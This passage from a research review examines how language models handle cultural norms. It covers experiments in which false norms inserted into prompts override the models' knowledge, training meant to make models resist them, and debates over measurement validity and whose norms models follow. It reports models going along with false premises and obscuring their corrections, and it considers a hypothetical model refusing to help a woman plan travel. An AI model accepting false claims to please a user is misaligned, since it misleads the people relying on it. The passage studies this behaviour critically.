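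This is good evidence that the models start from something close to their own picture of the United States, as the comparison of outputs on GSEN also suggested. But the researchers averaged each country's shift over that country's own scenarios, so differences between the scenarios could affect the ranking. The evidence would be stronger if they had named all 75 countries in the same scenarios.

### What happens when the prompt contains a false norm

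In the last of the eight conditions, the prompt named Indonesia and included the sentence "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving." The share of advice that matched the guide fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen, lower than with no information. When the models had to choose between two behaviours, they did worse than guessing.

The models rarely objected to a false norm in the prompt. Of the replies that didn't match the guide, only 5% to 14% followed the false norm while expressing doubt about it. Llama correctly advised that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite when the prompt named only the country, but presented declining as impolite after a prompt stated the opposite.

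Following a false norm in the prompt is not always a mistake, since the user may be describing one particular family or party. Qwen often treated the norm this way, attributing it to the prompt in 12 of the 15 replies that the researchers read. In five, it also described the usual custom before setting it aside. Llama presented the false norm as the country's custom in 12 of 15 replies, which is harder to defend.

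To find out what had happened to the models' knowledge, Arif and colleagues intervened while the models were answering. Their method relies on attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier words to later ones.

1. They took 400 scenarios and named only the country. Llama's advice matched the guide in 58.8% of them.
2. They added the false norm, and the figure fell to 18.0%.
3. They left the false norm in the prompt but blocked the answer's attention to it in every layer. The figure rose to 58.0%. In Gemma, the same step brought it to 66.5%, compared with 68.0% when the prompt contained no false norm.
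4. As a control, they blocked attention to the country, or to an equally long part of the situation. Neither raised the figure noticeably, so the recovery didn't come from disrupting the model in general.
5. They blocked attention to the false norm in only a few middle layers. Four of Llama's 32 layers accounted for 73% of the recovery, and six of Gemma's 48 for 86%.

They then split the scenarios by whether a model had given the documented advice when told only the country. For Qwen, whose design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, they used 200 scenarios and overwrote the internal states of the false norm with the average state of the situation text. The table shows how often the advice matched the guide.

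| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right from the country alone** | | | |
| False norm in the prompt | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| False norm blocked or overwritten | 88.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| **Not right from the country alone** | | | |
| False norm in the prompt | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| False norm blocked or overwritten | 13.9% | 25.8% | 22.9% |

In the first group, removing the false norm's influence restored the correct advice in most cases, so the models still had the knowledge and the false norm had overridden it. The second group's results were roughly what one would expect if the models had lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

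This is not very surprising, because a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training, and blocking a sentence is close to deleting it. The experiment is most useful for showing at which layers the sentence takes effect. True norms took effect at the same layers as false ones, which suggests that the models did little to compare a norm with what they had learned about the country before using it.

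### Suggesting a norm can produce agreement

How often the models resisted a false norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. The next table shows how often their advice still matched the guide when the prompt named the country and stated the same false norm in different ways.

| Presentation | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
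| Stated as a fact | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Stated as a fact, but before the prompt named the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Stated as a fact, then doubted ("I am not sure this is right") | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

All three models are small compared with commercial chatbots, and larger ones may resist more, as Qwen did when the prompt gave no source. But Qwen lost this advantage completely when the prompt cited a guide. This is a problem for systems that search a norm bank and add what they find to the prompt, because a false entry will look like a quotation from a guide.

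False premises are also a problem for elicitation. A researcher who writes "In Indonesia, guests expect the host to open gifts at once. What should the host do?" may get a confident account of a custom that doesn't exist, then count it as evidence of what the model has learned about Indonesia. The yes/no checks in NormSAGE and Multi-Cultural Norm Base were less leading because they asked whether a norm held instead of asserting it. But they still mentioned the norm, and CultureLens didn't test how much such a question influences the answer.

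Naming the country in a prompt can make models more likely to accept false norms as well as true ones. Gemma treated a true norm about pointing with the chin as a trick question when the prompt named no country, but accepted it when the prompt placed the scene in Samoa. Adding the country also reduced resistance to false norms by 10.6 percentage points in Llama and 8.6 in Gemma, though it made no clear difference in Qwen.

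Expressing doubt about a norm can also influence the model's advice. Qwen's advice matched the guide in 91% of scenarios when the user doubted the false norm, but in only about 75% when the prompt contained no norm. The doubt seems to have helped Qwen infer the true norm, which was the opposite of the false one. Doubt about a true norm could mislead a model in the same way.

Asking an open question before mentioning any norm is safer. Researchers who need to test a particular norm can state it in one conversation and its opposite in another. If the model agrees with both, its answers show only that it follows the prompt. Agreement can also be hard to recognise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often obscure their corrections of false statements with affirmative or indirect phrasing.

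### Training a model to resist

Arif and colleagues then trained the three models on reference answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, leaving out eight countries for testing. Training on prompts that named only the country improved the models' advice about countries but made them even more likely to follow false norms. When the models were given a false norm, only 4% to 15% of their advice for the countries in the training data matched the guide.

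Adding training examples with true and false norms, and reference answers that corrected the false ones, raised this to between 85% and 93%. It worked equally well for the eight countries left out of training, so the models had learned a way of handling stated norms, not just facts about particular countries.

The training made the models worse in two ways. When the prompt stated a true norm, their advice matched the guide 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before training. They also became much worse at following a person's genuine wishes, such as a host's request that a guest keep their shoes on, because they had learned to treat exceptions as errors. Llama did what the person had asked 25.6% of the time, down from 74.9%, and Qwen did so 21.0% of the time, down from 84.1%.

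Further training on examples of such requests brought Llama's rate to 100% and reduced its resistance to false norms about a named country by only about three points. But the test requests closely resembled those in training, and all of them were genuine. Llama might still accept a false claim worded as a request.

### Advice on real dilemmas

CultureLens scenarios are short and each is built around one documented norm, whereas real problems are messier. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. In one, a woman wants to know what to do after finding out, only because she asked, that her partner still goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend.

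Each model received the dilemma in Danish, with a request for advice and no sign that it was a test. A language model then extracted the actions that each reply recommended or advised against, and another matched them with the guests' suggestions. The final score is the average of two measures:

stated agreement = agreeing pairs / (all the model's suggestions + all the guests' suggestions),

explicit agreement = agreeing pairs / (agreeing pairs + conflicting pairs).

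A pair is an action that both the model and the guests mentioned. A pair agrees if both recommended the action or both advised against it.

Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 (27 billion), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.516 and 0.522, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest at 0.484. The scoring method makes these numbers look lower than they should. If two replies contain the same five suggestions, there are five agreeing pairs and ten suggestions, so stated agreement is only 0.5 and the final score is 0.75.

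The first measure also penalises long replies, because every suggestion the guests didn't make adds to the denominator. Mistral Small gave relatively short and general advice, so its lead may come more from its style than from any knowledge of Danish norms. The guests' advice is also an imperfect standard, because they were speaking publicly on an entertainment programme.

A good score may not reflect anything specifically Danish, since sensible people in many countries would tell the woman to talk to her partner. Kostiuk and colleagues plan to collect answers from other cultural groups, which would show whether a model agrees with Danes more than with those groups.

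### Rewarding a model for following a culture

A developer could also train a model to apply a culture's views in open conversation. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for nine countries with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They turned each country's most common answers to 62 World Values Survey questions into statements, such as that work should always come first. During training, GPT-4o mini compared each of the model's replies to questions with the relevant statements. A reply scored 1 if it supported at least one of them, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

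For Iraq, training with rewards raised the similarity between the model's survey answers and people's from 70.8 to 86.4, where 100 means identical distributions. Ordinary training on example answers reached only 75.0. GPT-4o also preferred the open answers of the model trained with rewards in most of the nine countries, but it was given the country's statements when it judged them. Its preference therefore shows that the answers fitted the survey's majority views, but doesn't show that Iraqis would find the advice better.

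The model trained on example answers could select the majority's answer in the survey, but in the paper's open-text examples it gave more general replies. One question was whether someone who has cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The rewarded model answered yes and cited the importance of family in Iraq. The other replied that the person might feel conflicted, and it listed things to consider.

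Zhao and colleagues count the first reply as better aligned, and it does follow the majority's view more closely. But the survey measures broad values, such as children's duty to care for their parents, and doesn't show what Iraqis would expect after a complete break. The person asking may also have good reasons for the break, so following the culture more closely can conflict with helping them.

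## What can these outputs show about a culture's values, and what can they not?

If a model prints "In Indonesia, it is impolite to open a present in front of the person who gave it," a researcher might take this as evidence that Indonesians care about sparing each other embarrassment, or that the model does. Both conclusions require several further inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

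| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model printed this sentence | The full prompt, the model's version and settings, and its other answers | The prompt suggested the norm, or the researcher picked out a striking answer |
| It does so reliably | Repeated runs with different wording, formats and order of options | The answer changes with the format |
| The sentence is true of Indonesia | Ratings from a broad range of people there | Only some Indonesians agree, or only guidebooks do |
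| The model uses the norm | Advice about a present when nobody has mentioned the norm | The model states the norm when asked but advises opening the present |
| The model shares the value behind it | Choices that favour the value in many different situations, even at a cost to other values | Another value, or a habit of answering, explains the same choices |

These claims are partly independent. A sentence can be true or false whether the model prints it once in a hundred attempts or every time. A model's own check on its norms can't establish the third claim, and the gap between reporting and applying norms shows that the fourth doesn't follow from the third.

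### Does the answer survive a change of format?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested reliability on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 four-point-scale questions from international opinion surveys. Without changing what the questions meant, they varied whether the options ran up or down the scale and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option.

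For comparison, the answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation between countries of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that. One study could therefore find that a model resembles one country, while another study with the options reversed finds that it resembles a different one. The order of the options also affects people's answers somewhat, but the comparison didn't measure how much the same changes would have moved them.

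In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each job application letter in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated which version they preferred. Asking for an explanation before the rating produced some of the largest shifts, as did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. These shifts are weaker evidence of instability than those from reversing the options, because reasoning can improve a judgment and a coach may look for different things than a manager does.

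Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer for a named country. On average, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which lie closer together than individual people's answers do.

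Khan and colleagues' last experiment examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues, based on forced-choice prompts, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries without a neutral option, it again favoured some over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time. They conclude that the forced choice produced the apparent preferences. But tuning may have taught GPT-4o to choose a neutral answer whenever there is one, and the forced choice may have exposed a real leaning. Neither format shows what the model would do if lives depended on its answer.

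Khan and colleagues do not consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and later studies have tried to find out which results hold up. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions about values, with 30 versions of the instructions and ten repeated runs of one version. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across versions) / spread between the models' average answers.

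In 42% of cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions, to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map that places countries by their survey answers, which is about the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1 units.

A drawback of the ratio is that when all the models agree on a question, the denominator is small and even slight noise will push the ratio above 1. A high ratio therefore shows that a question can't distinguish models from each other, but the question may still distinguish a model from a country. One broad result held across the changes in method. With neutral instructions, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in the half that emphasises self-expression over survival, along with most rich Western countries.

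Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, partly defend such tests. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios with two reasonable options, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. How often the models chose that option depended heavily on their role, averaging 57% when they acted for a user and 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour. But the models' ranking stayed similar across roles and topics. It also held between English and Russian, and between temperature settings, for the 11 models tested in those conditions. So it may be safer to say that one model is more secular than another than to say how secular either one is.

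Even the ranking, however, could partly reflect a tendency to choose whichever option comes second. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or freer option was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model with that tendency would score high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues also didn't vary the wording of the prompts, which was one of the main sources of noise in Nguyen and Ahmad's study.

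Questions about concrete situations may give steadier results than values questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed answers to a standard values questionnaire by 9.3%, relative to their average, but changed decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%. This is encouraging for research on norms, where most questions are about situations.

Still, consistent answers may not be meaningful. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites evidence that models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. A model that responded this way to questions about norms would consistently answer yes when asked whether Indonesians wait to open presents, and also when asked whether they open them at once.

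### How many people agree with the norm?

A sentence can be reliable and broadly true without showing how divided people are. Suppose 100 people in each of two societies say whether a dinner guest should wait for the host before eating.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| The guest should wait | 95 | 60 |
| The guest may start | 5 | 40 |
| Reported norm | "It is rude to start before the host" | "It is rude to start before the host" |
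| Chance that two people picked at random disagree | about 10% | 48% |

The reported norm is the same in both societies because it records only which side is larger. A model that always answers "wait" matches the majority in both. But nearly everyone in A agrees with that answer, while people in B are divided, so a hungry guest there has a fair chance of sitting next to someone who doesn't mind if they don't wait.

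Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied this kind of disagreement with PACT, a benchmark that sets cultural norms against personal preferences. They took norms from NORMAD and from a collection based on Wikipedia, then had GPT-4o write a preference that conflicted with each one. At a dinner in India, for example, the norm is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model being tested must choose whether to follow the norm or allow the preference. The scenarios also vary the two people's ages, genders and countries, and which of them favours the preference.

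PACT's main tests used GPT-5.4 mini and five small open models. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini most often allowed people's preferences to override a norm. Mistral almost always followed the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Country made more difference to the models' choices (7.8%) than age (1%) or gender (0.7%). The models allowed preferences to override norms more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This could reflect real differences in how strict norms are, or a stereotype about which societies are strict. PACT can't distinguish the two, because its scenarios have no correct answers.

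Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged seven of 63 scenarios, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. They said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The difference between the two answers was modest and varied by country. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow a preference themselves than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing.

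People agreed least when the scenario was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people know how much opinions vary at home but have a simpler picture of other places. If so, agreement among outsiders is weak evidence that a norm is accurate, since foreigners might agree on an Indian norm that Indians dispute.

The size of the groups could also affect this result. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular answer, and that share tends to be higher in small groups. If a population is evenly split, the more popular answer in a group of four will get 69% of the answers on average, compared with 62% in a group of ten. Only a few dozen people judged each scenario. If more of them judged their own country than a foreign one, agreement among those judging their own would look lower for that reason alone.

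The models then answered the same questions. GPT-5.4 mini matched the majority's choice most often. Qwen also did well on questions about what people would do themselves, but it was among the worst at matching the share of people who chose each option. The model in the dinner example likewise picked the majority's choice but got the shares wrong.

Borah and colleagues tested whether models could at least identify which scenarios divide people. They had models answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether a model's answers varied more on scenarios where people's did. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini, so role-play reproduces disagreement poorly. A model might still be able to estimate the split if a prompt asked for it directly.

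Disagreement within a country also appears in a larger study, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Models that simulated these communities produced a narrower range of values than the people had, and represented some subgroups better than others.

### From a norm to the value behind it

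As with the Japanese kinship terms, a norm about presents doesn't show the value behind it, even if every Indonesian agrees with it. Yao and colleagues asked people which values mattered most in a situation and how they would respond. They found that people could give similar answers for different reasons. People's answers to general questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in particular situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another.

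Researchers who want to know a society's values therefore have to ask about them. The reasons people give are not perfect evidence either, since people sometimes justify a habit after the fact, but they rule out some of the guesses an outsider might make.

The same difficulty applies to models. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence about a model's values: its ratings of possible responses to a situation, its choices between them, and the advice it wrote freely. In 10 of the 17 model configurations with usable data, the ratings reliably predicted the choices. But the order of values inferred from the ratings correlated at only 0.43 with the order inferred from the written advice. The paper concludes that the evidence doesn't support a single set of values for each model across all three formats. Part of the mismatch may arise because the programs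 that inferred values from the advice often disagreed with each other.

### Can a country stand for a culture?

The claim that a sentence is "true of Indonesia" also assumes that Indonesia is the right group to ask about. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that countries and lists of facts are poor substitutes for culture. Of the 57 papers they surveyed, 36% used nationality to define cultures, and 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Zhou and colleagues attribute these limitations to treating culture as a fixed set of facts, when people create and dispute it as they interact.

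One of their examples is that some Asian American high-school students imitate a foreign accent. A student may do it to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to mock someone at school. An entry such as "these students use a foreign accent" would miss this difference in purpose, which depends on who is listening.

Zhou and colleagues' most important argument about norm banks is that collections built by searching the web for statements about cultures mainly record the writers' stereotypes, and leave out whatever nobody thinks to comment on. For example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". Someone who asks for a pop provides evidence of the habit, while someone who writes "Midwesterners say pop" is describing what people believe about Midwesterners. The web searches find the second kind of text.

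They use "stereotype" in a linguist's sense, to mean a habit that people have noticed and talk about, so a stereotype can be true. Their argument applies less fully to language models than to web collections, because models are also trained on novels, letters and quarrels in which people follow norms without explaining them. But a prompt that asks for "the norms of Indonesia" may well draw more on text that explains norms than on text that shows people following them.

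Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aim for localisation, adapting a particular product to particular users. For a health chatbot, how much users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. This makes sense for building a chatbot, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether norms differ between Indonesia and Nigeria.

The best argument for shared survey items is that they let researchers compare places. A close study of one office in Jakarta may describe its norms far better than any survey could, but without similar questions in Lagos, nobody can tell which of those norms are specific to Jakarta and which are common to offices. Country is also a meaningful unit of comparison, because people in one country share laws, schools and news. In PACT, the country where a scenario took place predicted people's choices better than their own country, age or gender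 did. Country averages need not hide disagreement within a country if researchers also publish the spread.

Comparing cultures requires a question to mean the same thing in each one. During a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. The researchers think the term was unfamiliar. Survey specialists disagree about how serious such problems are. According to Didenko and colleagues, Christian Welzel and others consider the usual tests of equivalence too strict, while Bart Meuleman and others reply that ignoring them distorts the conclusions.

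This problem should affect questions about everyday behaviour less, because "talking on a bus" is easier to translate than "political freedom". Such questions can still miss what matters locally. Yao and colleagues had members of each community choose the situations they considered important and distinctive, and the communities chose differently. A study could ask every community some of the same questions and let each add its own. Only the shared questions would support a comparison, but the added ones would show what the comparison leaves out.

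### An archive, an average, or no values at all?

Researchers also disagree about what a model's answers are evidence of. Some treat models as archives of cultural knowledge. A model has learned from more writing about more societies than anyone could read, and it can predict the average American's judgment of everyday behaviour better than most Americans' own ratings do. On this view, a wrong answer often means that the prompt failed to retrieve the information. Support for this comes from the experiments in which models gave the right advice again once a false norm was blocked. If models are archives, they can describe a culture's norms accurately without having values of their own.

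Unlike a library book, a model's sentence has no author to look up, so a reader can't check it in the same way. The models' answers about how societies differ also correlate only weakly with GSEN, which suggests that some information is missing or very hard to retrieve.

Others see models as an average of mostly Western text. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, before developers had tuned it heavily. More than 93% of its training text was in English. Its summaries of documents from several countries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a matter of immigration control. The study was exploratory, and the researchers interpreted the summaries themselves. But it shows how a model's summary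 of one society's text could introduce another society's concerns without stating any opinion.

More recent evidence fits this view. Default answers lean towards rich Western countries, and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. The answers can't literally be an average, though, because tuning changes them and models sometimes exaggerate a country's differences. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the Western lean, because three Chinese models also showed it. But overlapping training text could explain that result, and their prompts were all in English.

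A more radical view is that models have no stable values to measure. The best evidence comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that approaches each trait from both directions. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, they estimated

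trait = 3 + (average on direct items − average on reversed items) / 2,

bias = (average on direct items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3.

A person who averages 4 on the direct items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1, which means it tends to agree with items regardless of their content. With only direct items, the model would have looked just as anxious as the person.

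Bias of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in the commercial models but still present. If the same is true of cultural values, a map of models' positions could mostly show which models tend to agree.

Meyer and colleagues, however, tested personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values or norms. Bias would also account for a large share of the differences between models even if they all had the same firm values. The models' trait scores did cluster near the midpoint, which makes firm shared traits less likely. But models' answers are not only habits of format, since their ratings predicted their choices in STONIC, where each pair of options appeared in both orders.

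These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims in the chain. A model could have learned a lot about gift-giving in Indonesia, give American advice by default, and have no settled view on sparing people embarrassment. The views do conflict over how to interpret a default answer. If a model calls arriving late "unacceptable" when no country is named, one researcher may see a Western norm and another a preference for negative answers. Testing both the norm and its opposite, as with false norms, would help separate these explanations.

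### Reporting a norm and endorsing it

These outputs cannot settle whose norms a model should follow. Johnson and colleagues cite David Hume's observation that it is hard to derive what ought to be from what is. The gap is easy to overlook in a survey of norms because the survey describes what people believe ought to happen. In their review of cultural research on language models, Liu and colleagues note that the field often neglects the distinction between describing a morality and prescribing one.

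One example is the Iranian taboo, mentioned earlier, on a married woman travelling abroad without her husband's permission. If a large survey found that most Iranians agree with this taboo, a model that reported their agreement would be accurate. But to conclude that the model should refuse to help a woman plan such a trip, we would need a further premise, such as "A model should follow the majority's norms wherever its user lives."

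There are arguments for that premise. An American company has little standing to decide how Iranians should live, and advice that ignores local reactions can get someone into trouble. There are also strong arguments against it. The user may reject the norm, and the people it restricts may have had little say in it. A larger or better survey would not help decide between these arguments, because the dispute is not about what Iranians think.

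The same gap exists when the norms are Western. Evidence that a model's default norms are close to the norms it describes for the United States doesn't show that the default is unfair. That conclusion needs a premise about fairness, for example that a product for the whole world shouldn't treat one society as normal. Many people would accept this premise, but measuring the model doesn't establish it.

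The opposite mistake is to let disapproval of a norm distort the report. A model that denied or softened the Iranian norm to avoid seeming to endorse it would mislead the woman, who needs to know how her family and the authorities might react. She can use an accurate report to obey the norm, get around it or argue against it.

People who accept the same facts can therefore want different things from a model. Johnson and colleagues distinguish *monism*, which holds that there is one correct moral ranking, from *relativism*, which denies any shared standards. They favour *pluralism*, the view that several conflicting values can be legitimate without being equally good in every situation. A monist might want the model to give everyone the same advice about the trip, and a relativist might want it to defer to local opinion. A pluralist would weigh the woman's freedom against her family's expectations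 and might reach different conclusions in different cases.

Yao and colleagues propose that a model's answers should match the whole distribution of judgments in a community. This gives minority views more weight than following the majority does, but taking the community's present views as the target is still an ethical choice. The proposal also leaves open what to tell any one person. In the society where 60 out of 100 people think a guest should wait for the host, a model could match the distribution by telling 60% of guests, chosen at random, to wait and the other 40% to start. A guest would learn more from hearing that opinion is divided, and could then decide for herself whether to wait.
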